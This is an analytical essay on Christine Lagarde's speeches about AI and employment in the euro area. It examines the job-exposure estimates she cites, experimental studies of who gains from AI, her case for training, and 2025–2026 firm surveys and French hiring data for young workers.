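# Christine Lagarde on AI and jobs in the euro area

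## Lagarde's position and the estimates of how many jobs are exposed to AI

Christine Lagarde is President of the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area, the 21 European Union countries that share the euro. The ECB's main task is to keep prices stable, while labour law, schools and unemployment benefits are mostly the responsibility of national governments. Lagarde, who previously led the French finance ministry and then the International Monetary Fund, has nonetheless spoken repeatedly since the spring of 2025 about how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect Europe's economy. She argues that AI need not destroy jobs on a large scale, but that it could widen inequality and strain Europe's social model.

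Part of that position rests on estimates of how many jobs are "exposed" to AI. Economists who make these estimates treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, and exposure is the overlap between those tasks and what AI can do. For example, an accounts clerk might enter invoices, match payments to bills, write to customers who pay late, and settle disputes by phone. If AI can do the first two and draft the letters, most of the clerk's tasks are exposed. Automation means AI does a task in place of a worker, as when software enters the invoices without the clerk. Augmentation means AI helps a worker do a task better or faster, as when the clerk drafts letters with AI and gets through twice as many, so the job changes but remains. Both can happen in the same job. How many clerks the firm keeps depends on factors that exposure scores don't measure, such as how much more bookkeeping the firm could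 sell and what it costs to dismiss someone.

### The Frankfurt speech of April 2025

Lagarde made the argument most fully on 1 April 2025, when she opened an ECB conference in Frankfurt. In *The transformative power of AI*, Lagarde (2025) said she could not tell whether AI would remake work within a few years or spread as slowly as earlier technologies did. She still wanted Europe to act as though an economic revolution were under way, because it had already suffered once from being slow. She said the tech sector explains about two thirds of the productivity gap that has opened between the EU and the United States since the turn of the century.

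The possible productivity gains from AI are large by European standards. Lagarde cites a cautious estimate that AI would add 0.3 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. Euro area TFP grew by only 0.5% a year over the previous decade. Goldman Sachs economists estimate that wide adoption would raise annual productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points.

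How such gains affect employment depends on how firms achieve them. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour, so it rises when output grows or when labour shrinks. A firm with 100 workers making 1,000 units can raise productivity by a quarter by making 1,250 units with the same staff or the same 1,000 units with 80 people. Lagarde draws this distinction but does not say which she expects. Her one example of AI already raising productivity is the US tech sector, where, she notes, output is expanding while employment falls.

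She then says that between 23% and 29% of workers in Europe are highly exposed to AI, a figure the press and other speakers have since repeated. She thinks this need not mean a "job apocalypse". Earlier technologies displaced some jobs and created others, and she thinks it reasonable to expect the same again, citing research by David Autor and colleagues on the new kinds of work that appeared between 1940 and 2018. This argument holds only if AI resembles those technologies, and Lagarde herself says it may differ by bringing faster change and by mainly benefiting people who are already ahead.

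Lagarde worries about the speed of change because Europe's social model and high levels of job protection, she said, make it hard to see how massive job reallocation could avoid a major backlash. She did not spell out the mechanism, but one explanation is that where dismissal is slow and costly, firms adjust mostly by not replacing people who retire or leave, and workers come to count on long tenure in one job. Firms can absorb a thirty-year shift this way, but a five-year shift would force them either to make mass dismissals, which would break that expectation, or to keep staff they no longer need. Both would be politically damaging. It therefore matters a great deal to Lagarde whether AI mainly automates jobs or augments them, since workers whose jobs are augmented still have to adapt but mostly keep their employer. She takes some comfort from research by the International Labour Organization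 (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, which found about 5% of jobs in advanced economies open to high automation and over 13% open to high augmentation. Even so, she expects inequality among workers to grow and wants heavy investment in skills to contain it.

Lagarde ends the speech by citing Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who in October 2024 described future AI as "a country of geniuses" in a data centre. She said Europe should act with the mindset that this future will likely arrive, but did not say that Amodei was right. Her position can be read as a form of insurance. Most of the money Europe spends on training people and building data centres and power grids would still buy something useful if very capable AI came late. If Europe waits and the forecast comes true, it loses the industry and faces the displaced workers at the same time.

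Lagarde asks Europe to plan for AI that can do what a country of geniuses can do, but she measures the risk to workers with estimates based on less capable systems. The AI she describes would overlap with nearly every task done at a desk. The share of highly exposed workers would then be far above 29%, and the ILO's 5% would also be out of date. The methods used to produce these estimates show how large the mismatch is.

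### What "highly exposed" means in the 23% to 29% figure

The range comes from *New Technologies and Jobs in Europe* (Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues, 2024), which the journal Economic Policy published in January 2025. The study covers 15 euro area countries and the United Kingdom from 2011 to 2019. Lagarde calls it ECB research. Two of its five authors work at the ECB, and all five state that the views are their own and not necessarily the bank's.

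They used two existing scores for exposure to AI, both built from O*NET, a US database that describes what people in each occupation do.

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built one measure of exposure to AI from workers' abilities. They started with records of AI's progress between 2010 and 2015 in applications such as image recognition, translation and strategy games. They then used a survey on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to link each application to the 52 abilities that O*NET lists, which range from verbal skills to physical strength. An occupation's score is the sum of the AI progress relevant to each ability, weighted by how common and how important that ability is in the job. Mathematicians, finance professionals and software developers score highest, and cleaners and manufacturing labourers score lowest.

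Michael Webb's score counts how often the verb and noun pairs in AI patents, such as "classify data" or "recognise image", also appear in an occupation's task descriptions. Its ranking is very different from the other measure's. Livestock farmers rank first and locomotive drivers fourth. University teachers rank last, with waiters, street sellers and general secretaries just above them.

Only one occupation group, physical and earth scientists, is in the top five of both lists. Albanesi and colleagues nevertheless call the overall rankings "quite similar" in their November 2024 draft and give a rank correlation of 0.64. But the table under their chart shows 0.64 for a different pair, Webb's AI score and Webb's score for ordinary software. For the two AI scores it shows 0.20 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation), so the two methods barely agree on which jobs are exposed to AI.

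The figure is a range because the study uses two scores of exposure to AI. For each score, it sorts occupations into thirds and counts the jobs in the upper third. That third held 23.1% of employment in 2019 by Webb's score and 29.4% by the Felten score. The gap is not a margin of error, because the two percentages count different sets of occupations.

The estimates also define "highly exposed" jobs as those in the upper third for exposure to AI. *Reports of AI ending human labour may be greatly exaggerated*, a plain summary for the ECB's website by Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues (2023), states this definition, but Lagarde's speech left it out. Because the cutoff is relative, it will always put a substantial minority of jobs in the top group, whatever AI can do. The 23% to 29% is therefore the share of jobs that AI is more likely to affect than others, by one measure or the other,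 and not an estimate of how many jobs are in danger.

### Employment and wages in the exposed occupations

The study's real question was what happened to the exposed occupations. For each combination of occupation, sector and country, Albanesi and colleagues took the change in its share of employment between 2011 and 2019, and related it to the occupation's place in the exposure ranking:

change in share = sector constant + β × exposure rank + error

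The rank runs from 1 to 100. With Webb's score, β is 0.104, so the employment share of a group of jobs 25 places higher in the ranking grew about 2.6% more. These percentages are relative to the group's share, so an extra 2.6% would take a group from 1% of a country's jobs to 1.026%. The table uses the same 25-place difference for occupations grouped by their workers' average age and education. The age figures are the study's coefficients multiplied by 25.

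| Occupations | Webb score | Felten score |
|---|---|---|
| All | +2.6% | +4.3% |
| Youngest third, by workers' average age | +5.3% | +5.5% |
| Middle third by age | +2.7% | +3.3% |
| Oldest third by age | no clear link | +3.6% |
| Lowest and middle thirds by education | no clear link | no clear link |
| Highest third by education | +3.1% | +6.6% |

Exposed occupations grew, and the growth was in jobs that employ graduates and younger people. The study finds no clear relation between exposure and relative wages, though the ECB summary reports slightly worse wage growth in exposed occupations by the Felten score. The pay data are crude because the survey records only which tenth of the national pay distribution a worker falls into. Albanesi and colleagues add that collective bargaining holds relative wages steady in much of Europe, so any adjustment would occur through employment instead.

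This finding appears to support Lagarde's view, but it is a weak basis for a forecast because the data stop in 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared. Albanesi and colleagues say that they leave out generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, which was the subject of the 2025 debate. The study covers the decade of image recognition, recommendation algorithms and fraud detection.

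It also does not show that AI caused the growth. The jobs at the top of the Felten list are in software, finance and science, and European employers had many reasons unrelated to AI to hire in those fields during the 2010s. Albanesi and colleagues point out that European hiring is unlikely to have shaped the scores, because both scores come from US data. But a third factor could still have influenced both the scores and the hiring. Albanesi and colleagues disclaim any causal reading and think only closely controlled studies of individual firms could support one.

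An occupation's share of employment can also rise even as the total number of jobs falls. Albanesi and colleagues suggest in their introduction that AI-enabled automation would not lower total employment in Europe, but a page later they call their analysis "silent" on that question. The second statement is correct. They also cite research on US local labour markets which found that AI adoption reduced overall employment, and they note that this result and their own could both be true.

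Lagarde used the study only for the size of the exposed group. She based her reassurance about jobs on history and the ILO.

### The ILO's 5% and 13%, and their revision

The ILO estimate is closer to what Lagarde needed, because it covers generative AI and is meant to separate automation from augmentation. Paweł Gmyrek, Janine Berg and David Bescond published it in August 2023. They gave the language model GPT-4 the tasks that the international classification of occupations lists for each job, and had it score every task between 0 and 1 for how far such a model could do it. They then looked at each occupation's average score and the spread of scores across its tasks.

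A high average with little spread means AI could do nearly all of the job, which they counted as automation potential. A low average with a wide spread means AI could do a few tasks well while the rest still need a person, which they counted as augmentation potential. If the accounts clerk's four tasks scored 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the job would fall under automation. A nurse who writes up notes (0.8) but also lifts, injects and comforts patients (0.1 each) would fall under augmentation.

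The upper-third cut-off in Albanesi and colleagues roughly fixes in advance how many jobs will pass it. These cut-offs do not, so the 5% is more of a finding than the 23% to 29%. But it measures technical potential and does not show whether employers actually replaced clerks or kept nurses. The label "augmentation" is inferred from the mix of tasks, and a firm whose ten nurses each save an hour a day on notes could still decide to employ nine. It is also somewhat odd to ask a language model to grade its own abilities.

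The 2025 revision partly addresses this. In *Generative AI and jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the index with Poland's National Research Institute, starting from Polish occupational data. The new version draws on nearly 30,000 tasks and more than 50,000 human assessments, according to Harrington's *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs*. It still uses AI models, but now to extend the answers that people gave in the survey.

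The revised index sorts exposed occupations into four levels by how automatable their tasks are. Párraga Pérez (2025) reports in *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* that about 25% of workers worldwide are in jobs with some exposure, and 3.3% are in the highest group. In rich countries, a more useful guide for Europe, 34% of employment has some exposure, compared with 11% in low-income countries, according to the summary in Aix-Marseille University's *Generative AI and Jobs*. These are the ILO figures to use now, but they cannot directly replace the old ones, because the 3.3% is a world figure while Lagarde's 5% was for advanced economies, and the four-level index has no obvious equivalent of the 13%. The ILO still thinks jobs are more likely to be transformed than replaced.

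Clerical jobs are among the most exposed in the new index, but general secretaries were among the five least exposed occupations on Webb's list. Secretaries' work changed little between the two exercises, while AI became able to write. Every exposure score depends on when it was made. The Felten score reflects progress up to 2015, the ILO's first estimate reflects what a 2023 language model could do, and the revision dates from May 2025. As the technology improves, the scores become outdated and nearly always understate exposure.

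### Bratislava, and after

On 24 November 2025, Lagarde argued for adopting AI quickly in a speech in Bratislava, at a forum on AI and education that formed part of an OECD event. The speech, *The transformative power of AI* (Lagarde, 2025), had the same main title as her Frankfurt speech but a different emphasis. She said that Europe had missed the chance to go first but could still be a strong second mover by using existing AI across its many industries rather than trying to outdo the leading models. Annual productivity growth could be about 1.3 percentage points higher if AI spreads as electricity did in the 1920s, or 0.8 points higher if it follows the American digital boom of the late 1990s. Central Banking's *Lagarde says talk of AI bubble misses ‘bigger picture’* described her as a former AI sceptic, although she had shown little scepticism in Frankfurt nearly eight months earlier.

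Lagarde says very little about learning in the speech, although she gave it at a forum on education. She mentions workers once, when she recalls that electrification moved them from old tasks to new ones. She includes skills in a list of what computers required before they brought benefits. She does not mention job losses, retraining or the social model.

The omission matters because in Bratislava in November Lagarde largely answered a question she had left open in Frankfurt in April. She had asked then whether change would come faster than in earlier transitions, and had warned that Europe might not bear it politically if it did. In Bratislava she argued that it may well come faster. Electricity took some thirty years to show up clearly across the economy, but AI runs on devices people already own, takes instructions in ordinary language and can speed up research, including research on AI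 itself. She even expected it to arrive "sooner than our institutions and regulations are prepared for". She presented this as a reason to remove obstacles. Her Frankfurt argument implies that it was also a reason to worry about a backlash, but she did not connect the two.

Her later remarks about jobs have mostly been calm. In February 2026 she saw no signs of mass layoffs, according to domain-b's *ECB’s Lagarde says AI is boosting productivity*. In June she warned that financial crises, not technology, destroy jobs and savings (Stan, 2026, *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises*).

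On 14 September 2026 she spoke at the Hofburg in Vienna, mainly about how Europe could pay for its own data centres and chips. She touched on work when she said that rapid use of AI could raise euro area productivity by up to 4% over a decade, and that Europe needs this to cushion its shortage of workers (News.at, *Lagarde und Van der Bellen fordern Kapitalmarktunion für KI*, 2026). If the 4% is a total for the ten years, as the wording suggests, it comes to about 0.4% a year, which is near the cautious estimate from Frankfurt and half the lower figure from Bratislava. In the discussion afterwards she also doubted the motives of Amodei and other AI executives who had just called for a slowdown (Ecker, *Lagarde in Wien*, 2026). This does not contradict what she said in Frankfurt, because she can distrust Amodei's motives and still plan around his forecast.

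The point about labour shortages strengthens Lagarde's case. In an ageing economy with too few workers, AI that does some of the work partly relieves the shortage, and people whose tasks disappear can move into vacant jobs if they are able to do them. An accounts clerk, for example, could not take a nursing job without training as a nurse.

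## Experiments on who gains from AI, and Lagarde's case for training

Lagarde said in April 2025 that inequality in the labour market was likely to rise even if AI augments more than it automates. She acknowledged that early studies had found the largest gains among less skilled workers. But she said that in newer studies of more complex work, such as scientific research, running a business and investing, the best performers gained most and some weaker ones gained nothing. She expected demand to rise for skilled people who use AI well, while people less able to learn new skills could suffer.

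Little of the research she cited supports the newer pattern. MIT has since disowned the paper on scientific research, and the paper on investing is about something else. The remaining study is an experiment with 640 small businesses in Kenya. Later work does support parts of her argument.

### Customer support

The early finding comes from a software company that gave its customer support staff an assistant built on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. The assistant followed each customer chat and suggested replies. Staff got it at different times, so researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) reported that the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14% on average, and by 34% among new and low-skilled staff. In a later version covering 5,172 agents, they put the gains at 15% and 30%.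 The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell a little.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant learned how the best agents handle customers and passed this on to the others. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised test at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. For four weeks in January and February 2024, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 support agents, all with less than a year in the job. With the assistant, customer ratings rose by 0.81 points on a five-point scale for the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings, and fell by 0.28 for the fifth with the highest. Customers of the top fifth were also slightly more likely to come back with the same problem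 within three days. Ni and colleagues tentatively suggest that the top agents did worse because they spent longer in other chats while their customers waited.

The gain for the agents who started lowest looks too large. They used the assistant in about 39% of their chats, so to produce that gain it would have to raise the rating by around two points in those chats. Some of the rise may be agents recovering from an unlucky month, unless they were compared strictly with agents who started equally low and had no assistant.

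People who work at the same help desk tend to have similar schooling, so neither study shows whether AI narrows the wider gap between people with more and less education. To find out, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 online and gave them the same business problem to solve. They found that the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher without AI (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread) but only 0.139 higher with it, so AI closed about three quarters of the gap.

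### Running a business in Kenya

Unlike support agents, who answer questions that customers have already asked, small business owners must first work out what the problem is and then act on the answer. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested whether AI helps with this. They recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, who ran businesses such as fast-food joints and poultry farms. They randomly selected some to get advice from a GPT-4 "mentor" over WhatsApp and gave the rest a standard business guide.

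On average, the mentor had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median did nearly 10% worse with it, and those above the median did about 15% better. The study gives stronger evidence that AI advice can harm weaker performers than that it helps strong ones. If the mentor had no effect, chance would produce a difference as large as the weaker owners' loss less than 1% of the time, and one as large as the stronger owners' gain about 7% of the time.

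In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues attribute the weaker owners' worse results to which parts of the advice they chose to act on. Weaker and stronger owners asked much the same questions and got much the same advice. The mentor offered three to five suggestions for each question, so an owner had to judge which ones would suit the business. The researchers had first thought the weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems.

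Lagarde attributed the difference between early and newer studies to the complexity of the task. Complexity does not fully explain it, because Cruces and colleagues also set a business problem and found that AI narrowed the gap. Their participants only had to hand in an answer, whereas the Kenyan owners faced the consequences of theirs. AI may favour stronger performers mainly when people have to choose among its suggestions and carry them out. Models newer and better than GPT-4 might weaken this effect by giving advice that needs less sorting.

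### The citations on science and investing

Lagarde's source on scientific research was a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at MIT. On 16 May 2025, six weeks after the speech, MIT published *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), in which it said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT had asked the website hosting the paper to mark it as withdrawn. The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers thanked in a footnote, added that nobody should rely on the paper's findings in academic or public discussion.

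Lagarde could not have known this in April, because MIT had kept its review confidential. Still, she no longer has any evidence on scientific research to support her argument. Her two remaining sources are about business owners and investors, but her conclusion is about inequality among workers.

On investing, Lagarde cited *From Transcripts to Insights*, by Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023). They had GPT-3.5 read transcripts of calls in which company executives answer analysts' questions, and used its output to measure each company's exposure to political, climate and AI-related risks. For political and climate risk, these measures predicted swings in share prices better than older methods based on counting words. This suggests that AI can help investors, but it doesn't suggest that AI helps good investors more than bad ones.

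Lagarde may have meant to cite a later paper by the same three researchers and two colleagues, which does make that comparison. *AI, Investment Decisions, and Inequality*, published in December 2024, tested how well people forecast company earnings with the help of ChatGPT summaries. LeCompte reports in *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* that summaries suited to the reader's knowledge improved accuracy by 18% among sophisticated participants and by 7% among the others. Both groups therefore benefited, though the sophisticated participants gained more, as Lagarde said.

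Evidence from real markets is mixed. *Generative AI and Asset Management* finds that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 3% to 5% a year higher than those that did not, while other kinds of fund saw no significant gain. But Xiumin Martin, who studied how ChatGPT affects trading, thinks the tool is shrinking the information gap between large institutions and some small investors, who could not afford earlier AI tools (WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025)).

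### Why a smaller gap in performance does not settle pay or jobs

Even where AI clearly helps weaker workers most, they may not end up better off. Suppose a help desk has five fast agents who each solve ten problems an hour and five slow ones who each solve six, for a total of 80. If AI makes the slow agents 30% faster, the desk can solve 89. If customers still bring only 80 problems an hour, the company can dismiss one slow agent and keep up. The gap in speed between the remaining fast and slow agents would almost halve, but one of the slow agents would have lost their job.

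The company could instead hire more beginners, because each is now worth more to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention both possibilities and say their study was not designed to show effects on wages or total employment.

In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, the economist Guy Lichtinger makes a broader criticism of these experiments, which is that they give everyone the same task and a tool to help with it, while people in real workplaces do different tasks. In a law firm, junior lawyers draft memos and partners look after clients. An experiment might show that AI helps juniors write better memos, but it would miss a partner who uses the same AI to write them without a junior. Inequality between occupations could also grow if AI makes well-paid desk workers much more productive and does little for low-paid service workers.

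Lichtinger also describes an opposite effect, in which AI reduces the expertise needed for a well-paid occupation, so more people can enter it and the extra competition holds down pay at the top. For example, an accounts clerk who could do an accountant's work with AI might earn more, while accountants earned less. He considers it an open question whether AI will reduce inequality overall.

These arguments support Lagarde's warning better than the studies she cited do. Inequality could rise in the ways Lichtinger describes even if AI helps the weakest workers most at every task.

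### What training could and could not do

Lagarde said Europe can adopt AI without breaking its social model, but only with "massive complementary investments in skills". "Complementary" means that the training makes the technology more useful. She did not say how much Europe should spend, who should pay or what kind of programme she had in mind.

Lagarde said training would not have to turn everyone into a coder, because requiring that would probably set the bar too high. She cited a 2024 study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to argue that most workers exposed to AI will not need specialised AI skills, and that the skills most in demand in highly exposed jobs will be linked to management and business. She thinks many people can learn these skills.

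The Kenyan experiment partly supports her, since only the owners who already ran their businesses well seemed to benefit from AI. But knowing which skills employers want does not show that a course can teach them, or that people who take the course will find work. An accounts clerk with a new certificate in project management would compete with people who have managed projects for years. Lagarde's case for training is also in tension with her advice to prepare for AI that resembles a country of geniuses, because such AI could do much of the management and business work too.

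Otis and colleagues cite earlier research on teaching business skills to entrepreneurs in poorer countries. Training programmes brought modest but meaningful improvements, usually at a cost of hundreds of dollars per person. Handing out written or online material had no effect, because people rarely used it. If the same holds in Europe, governments could not train workers cheaply by putting courses online. They would have to pay for teaching and probably for people's time away from work.

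Teaching people to use AI well may be easier. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes an experiment in an educational setting, where gains depended on how well people could state a goal, interpret the AI's answers and refine them. A little training and guidance narrowed the differences between users without lowering average performance.

However, using AI does not automatically build skills. When Cruces and colleagues gave their participants a follow-up exercise without AI, the more educated group was clearly ahead again. People who had used the assistant intensively did well on the original task whether or not they tried hard, but they did much better on the follow-up only if they had also put sustained effort into the original task.

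The help desk result is more hopeful. When technical faults cut off the assistant, agents still solved more problems than before they first received it, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. The agents had used it with real customers in their daily work, whereas the online participants had used it for a single task, so regular practice on the job may teach more than a short exercise.

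All of this evidence concerns people who keep doing the same kind of work. A person who loses a job to AI may need a different occupation, an income while learning it and an employer willing to take on a beginner. None of these experiments followed anyone through such a change, and Lagarde cited no research on whether retraining works. Yet she fears that large movements of workers between jobs would cause a backlash in Europe. Her case for training is plausible for people whose jobs change, but she has not shown that training would help people whose jobs disappear.

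### Income that goes to owners instead of workers

Training can reduce inequality among workers, but it does not directly change how income is divided between workers and the owners of capital, such as company shares, data centres and AI models. Suppose a firm earns €100 million and pays €60 million of it in wages. If it replaces some staff with AI, it might pay €45 million in wages and €5 million for the AI, and keep the €10 million it saves as extra profit. Even if the remaining staff were better trained and better paid than before, workers as a group would receive less.

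Kristalina Georgieva, who succeeded Lagarde as head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), warned on 12 October 2026 that AI risked tilting the economy from labour towards capital, and called it a "slow-moving tsunami", according to The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026). She was also worried about tax revenue. European governments raise much of their money from wages, so a shift towards profits could leave them with less to spend on training just as more people need it. Lagarde spoke about the distribution of wealth at Davos in January 2026, but the remedy she had proposed in Frankfurt addressed differences in skill.

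Chen and Meng's theoretical model in *When AI Levels the Playing Field* (2026) assumes that AI makes workers more alike at any given task while shifting value to assets that few people own. Overall inequality can then rise even as differences in performance shrink. The result depends on whether AI is a proprietary product or a commodity that anyone can use, how concentrated ownership is, and how much of their profits firms share with staff. The model suggests that competition between AI suppliers and wider ownership of assets could matter as much as training.

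Georgieva does not expect AI to reduce the total number of jobs. Speaking in Bangkok on 16 October, she said an IMF study had found that about 10% of jobs might be new or transformed and that repetitive work would disappear. She added that people who profit from the investment boom would spend more on services, creating jobs there, but that "services don't pay a lot" (Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*). Her example was young people who would once have gone into routine professional work and now serve coffee at Starbucks.

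Those young people would lack well-paid jobs, but not necessarily skills, and a management course would not create such jobs. Training would help more where employers are short of workers, but those employers may need quite different skills from the business skills Lagarde recommended.

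## What employment data and company surveys show so far

At a hearing of the European Parliament's economic committee on 26 February 2026, Markus Ferber, a German member of the Parliament, asked Lagarde whether AI might raise productivity enough to hold down inflation, as some Americans argue. According to the transcript, *Monetary Dialogue with Christine Lagarde, President of the European Central Bank* (European Parliament, 2026), she replied that AI was already raising productivity and that Europe, including its small and medium-sized firms, was benefiting as much as others. She said she did not yet know how AI would affect the labour market. The ECB was not yet seeing "the waves of redundancies that are feared", she said, but would be "extremely attentive".

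Lagarde made similar remarks later in the year. In June she blamed financial crises, not technology, for destroying jobs, and in September she described AI as a way to ease Europe's shortage of workers. Both remarks came before French researchers published new figures on young people's jobs in October.

There is better evidence for Lagarde's claims about redundancies than for her claims about productivity. But some people may be losing out even without redundancies.

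### Is AI already raising productivity?

In *From resilience to strength* (Lagarde, 2025), a speech in Frankfurt on 21 November, three months before the hearing, Lagarde said that employment in Europe usually grows about half as fast as GDP but has grown almost as fast since the pandemic. Between the end of 2021 and the middle of 2025, GDP rose by 4.3% and the number of people in work by 4.1%, or 6.3 million. It is hard to find a large productivity gain in these figures.

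Lagarde counted this as a strength, because people with new jobs spend more, which helps create more jobs. It also means output per worker rose by only about 0.2% in three and a half years. Had the usual pattern held, employment would have grown by a little over 2%, and output per worker by about as much.

If AI had made European workers much more productive, GDP should have grown faster than employment. The figures, which run to mid-2025, are hard to reconcile with a large gain. A small gain is still possible, because exports were weak and manufacturers that keep their staff through a slump produce less per worker, which could have masked it. More people have also started using AI since mid-2025.

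Lagarde told Parliament that the ECB's data and surveys showed the benefits of AI. One of those surveys, the Survey on the Access to Finance of Enterprises (SAFE), which the ECB runs with the European Commission, now includes questions about AI. In the 2026 ECB staff paper *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues analysed the answers that about 6,000 firms in 12 countries gave in June and December 2025. About 70% of firms used AI in some way, but only 7% made significant use of it. On average, firms that used AI were not statistically significantly more likely to have raised their productivity than firms that did not. AI users did clearly better only in information technology and research, where even light users did so.

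This result may understate the gains. Ferrando and colleagues had to infer productivity from firms' answers about turnover and staff. They counted a firm as more productive if its turnover rose and its staff did not, or if its turnover held steady while its staff shrank. They left out firms where both rose, because the answers don't show which rose faster. A company that doubled its sales with 10% more staff would therefore be left out, and such companies may be more common among heavy users of AI.

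Other research fits Lagarde's view better. *AI and the US labour market* (Moder and Pommer, 2026) reports that Aldasoro and colleagues, in a January 2026 working paper, found higher productivity gains at European firms that adopted AI and no sign that it was replacing workers in the short term. In France, 31% of the firms that used generative AI in early 2026 told the central bank that they had already seen productivity gains (Genre and Parpais, 2026).

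Workers are more enthusiastic. In the ECB's survey of consumers, the share of workers who use AI on the job doubled from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, and users reported saving a median of three hours a week (Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026)). Three hours is about 8% of a normal working week. But workers may overestimate the time they save, and their employers produce more only if workers use that time for other useful work. Some European firms are probably getting more done with AI, but Lagarde's answer made the gains sound more widespread than the ECB's own survey suggests.

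### Do firms that use AI hire more people or fewer?

Six days after the hearing, ECB economists Lebastard and Sondermann (2026) published *Artificial Intelligence* on the bank's blog. They used SAFE answers from about 5,000 firms to examine whether those using AI were adding or cutting staff. They adjusted for firm size, age, sector and country, and for changes in turnover, profits and investment, because all of these affect hiring.

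Overall, there was no significant difference in hiring between firms that used AI and firms that did not. Firms that used it heavily were about 4% more likely to be taking on staff, and firms that invested in it were nearly 2% more likely. These figures appear to be percentage points, so if 20 in every 100 firms without AI were taking on staff, about 24 in every 100 similar firms that used it heavily would be.

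This effect comes from small firms, as AI made no difference to employment at large ones. Firms that used AI for research and innovation tended to grow, while those that used it to cut labour costs hired less and laid off more. Only 15% of firms using AI gave cutting labour costs as a reason, too few to outweigh the others. This is reassuring for 2025, but the share could rise as AI becomes able to do more of the work.

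Heavy users also expect to keep growing. *Adopting and investing in AI* (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, 2026), an earlier article on the December survey, reports that they planned to increase their staff by 2.8% over the next year, compared with 0.6% for firms without AI. This gap of 2.2 percentage points shrinks to 1.3 after adjusting for size, sector and country. It is 1.1 points in the later staff paper, which also adjusts for recent turnover and investment, but that estimate is imprecise. So about half of the gap comes from other differences between the two groups of firms, and some of the rest may as well.

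The ECB asked firms only about the present and the coming year. Firms are more pessimistic about the years after that. Some 7,000 French firms expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over three years, according to Genre and Parpais. More than a quarter of German firms expect it to lead to job cuts within five years, according to an ifo Institute survey reported by Reuters (Aaj TV's *AI may be creating instead of destroying jobs for now*).

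The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (June 2026) noted that the first few redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT. It concluded that research cannot yet determine the total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms still make only modest use of AI.

### What company surveys miss

A firm may use AI because it is already growing. A software company that wins a large contract, for example, needs more people and can afford better tools. In the survey it looks like a heavy AI user that is hiring, even if AI had nothing to do with the contract. Adjusting for turnover and profits removes part of this problem, but managers often know about new business before it appears in either.

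Company surveys miss jobs lost at firms that have closed. If a translation agency with ten employees loses its customers to AI and shuts down, it isn't there to report the lost jobs, and its former customers, who now translate with AI, report steady staff numbers. Company surveys also miss freelancers, who are on nobody's payroll. Moder and Pommer cite a study of a large online hiring platform, where freelancers in the occupations most affected by generative AI got less work and earned less.

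Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can also suggest that AI increases total employment when it actually reduces it. If a firm that uses AI takes customers from a rival that doesn't, it might hire two people while the rival dismisses three. The comparison would favour the AI user, even though the two firms together would employ one person fewer.

AI can also lead firms to advertise fewer jobs without dismissing anyone. If a firm hires three people with AI but would have hired five without it, the two people who might have had the other jobs never learn of them, and the firm still counts as growing.

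Ferrando and colleagues call their results a snapshot that cannot show longer-term risks of displacement. The results are also becoming dated, because the firms surveyed were describing the AI they had in 2025, and Lagarde told the same hearing that AI products were replacing one another at a speed she did not think anyone had seen before.

### Fewer openings for young people in France

Administrative records can show some of what surveys miss because they count people starting and leaving jobs. On 8 October 2026 the Banque de France, the French central bank, published a study based on such records by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues in *Generative AI*. They tracked permanent contracts among people aged 21 to 29 from January 2019 to March 2026 and combined the records with the bank's survey of which firms use AI.

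To decide which occupations were exposed, they had a language model judge how far AI could do the tasks in each one, taking account of the expertise, physical presence and human contact that the work requires. Translators, journalists and financial analysts were among the most exposed. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the changes between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and March 2026:

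| Permanent contracts, ages 21 to 29 | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Hires | −28% | −7.5% |
| Contracts ending | −23% | −6% |

Employers now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year on permanent contracts in the occupations most exposed to AI. But total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

These findings are compatible. Imagine a company with 1,000 people in exposed jobs, where 200 leave and 200 join in a normal year. If both numbers fall to 150, the company still has 1,000 people. It has made no one redundant and would report no change in a survey, but 50 people it would have hired are still looking for a job. With the French percentages, 144 would join and 154 would leave, so the company would shrink by just 1%, which is easy to miss when comparing firms.

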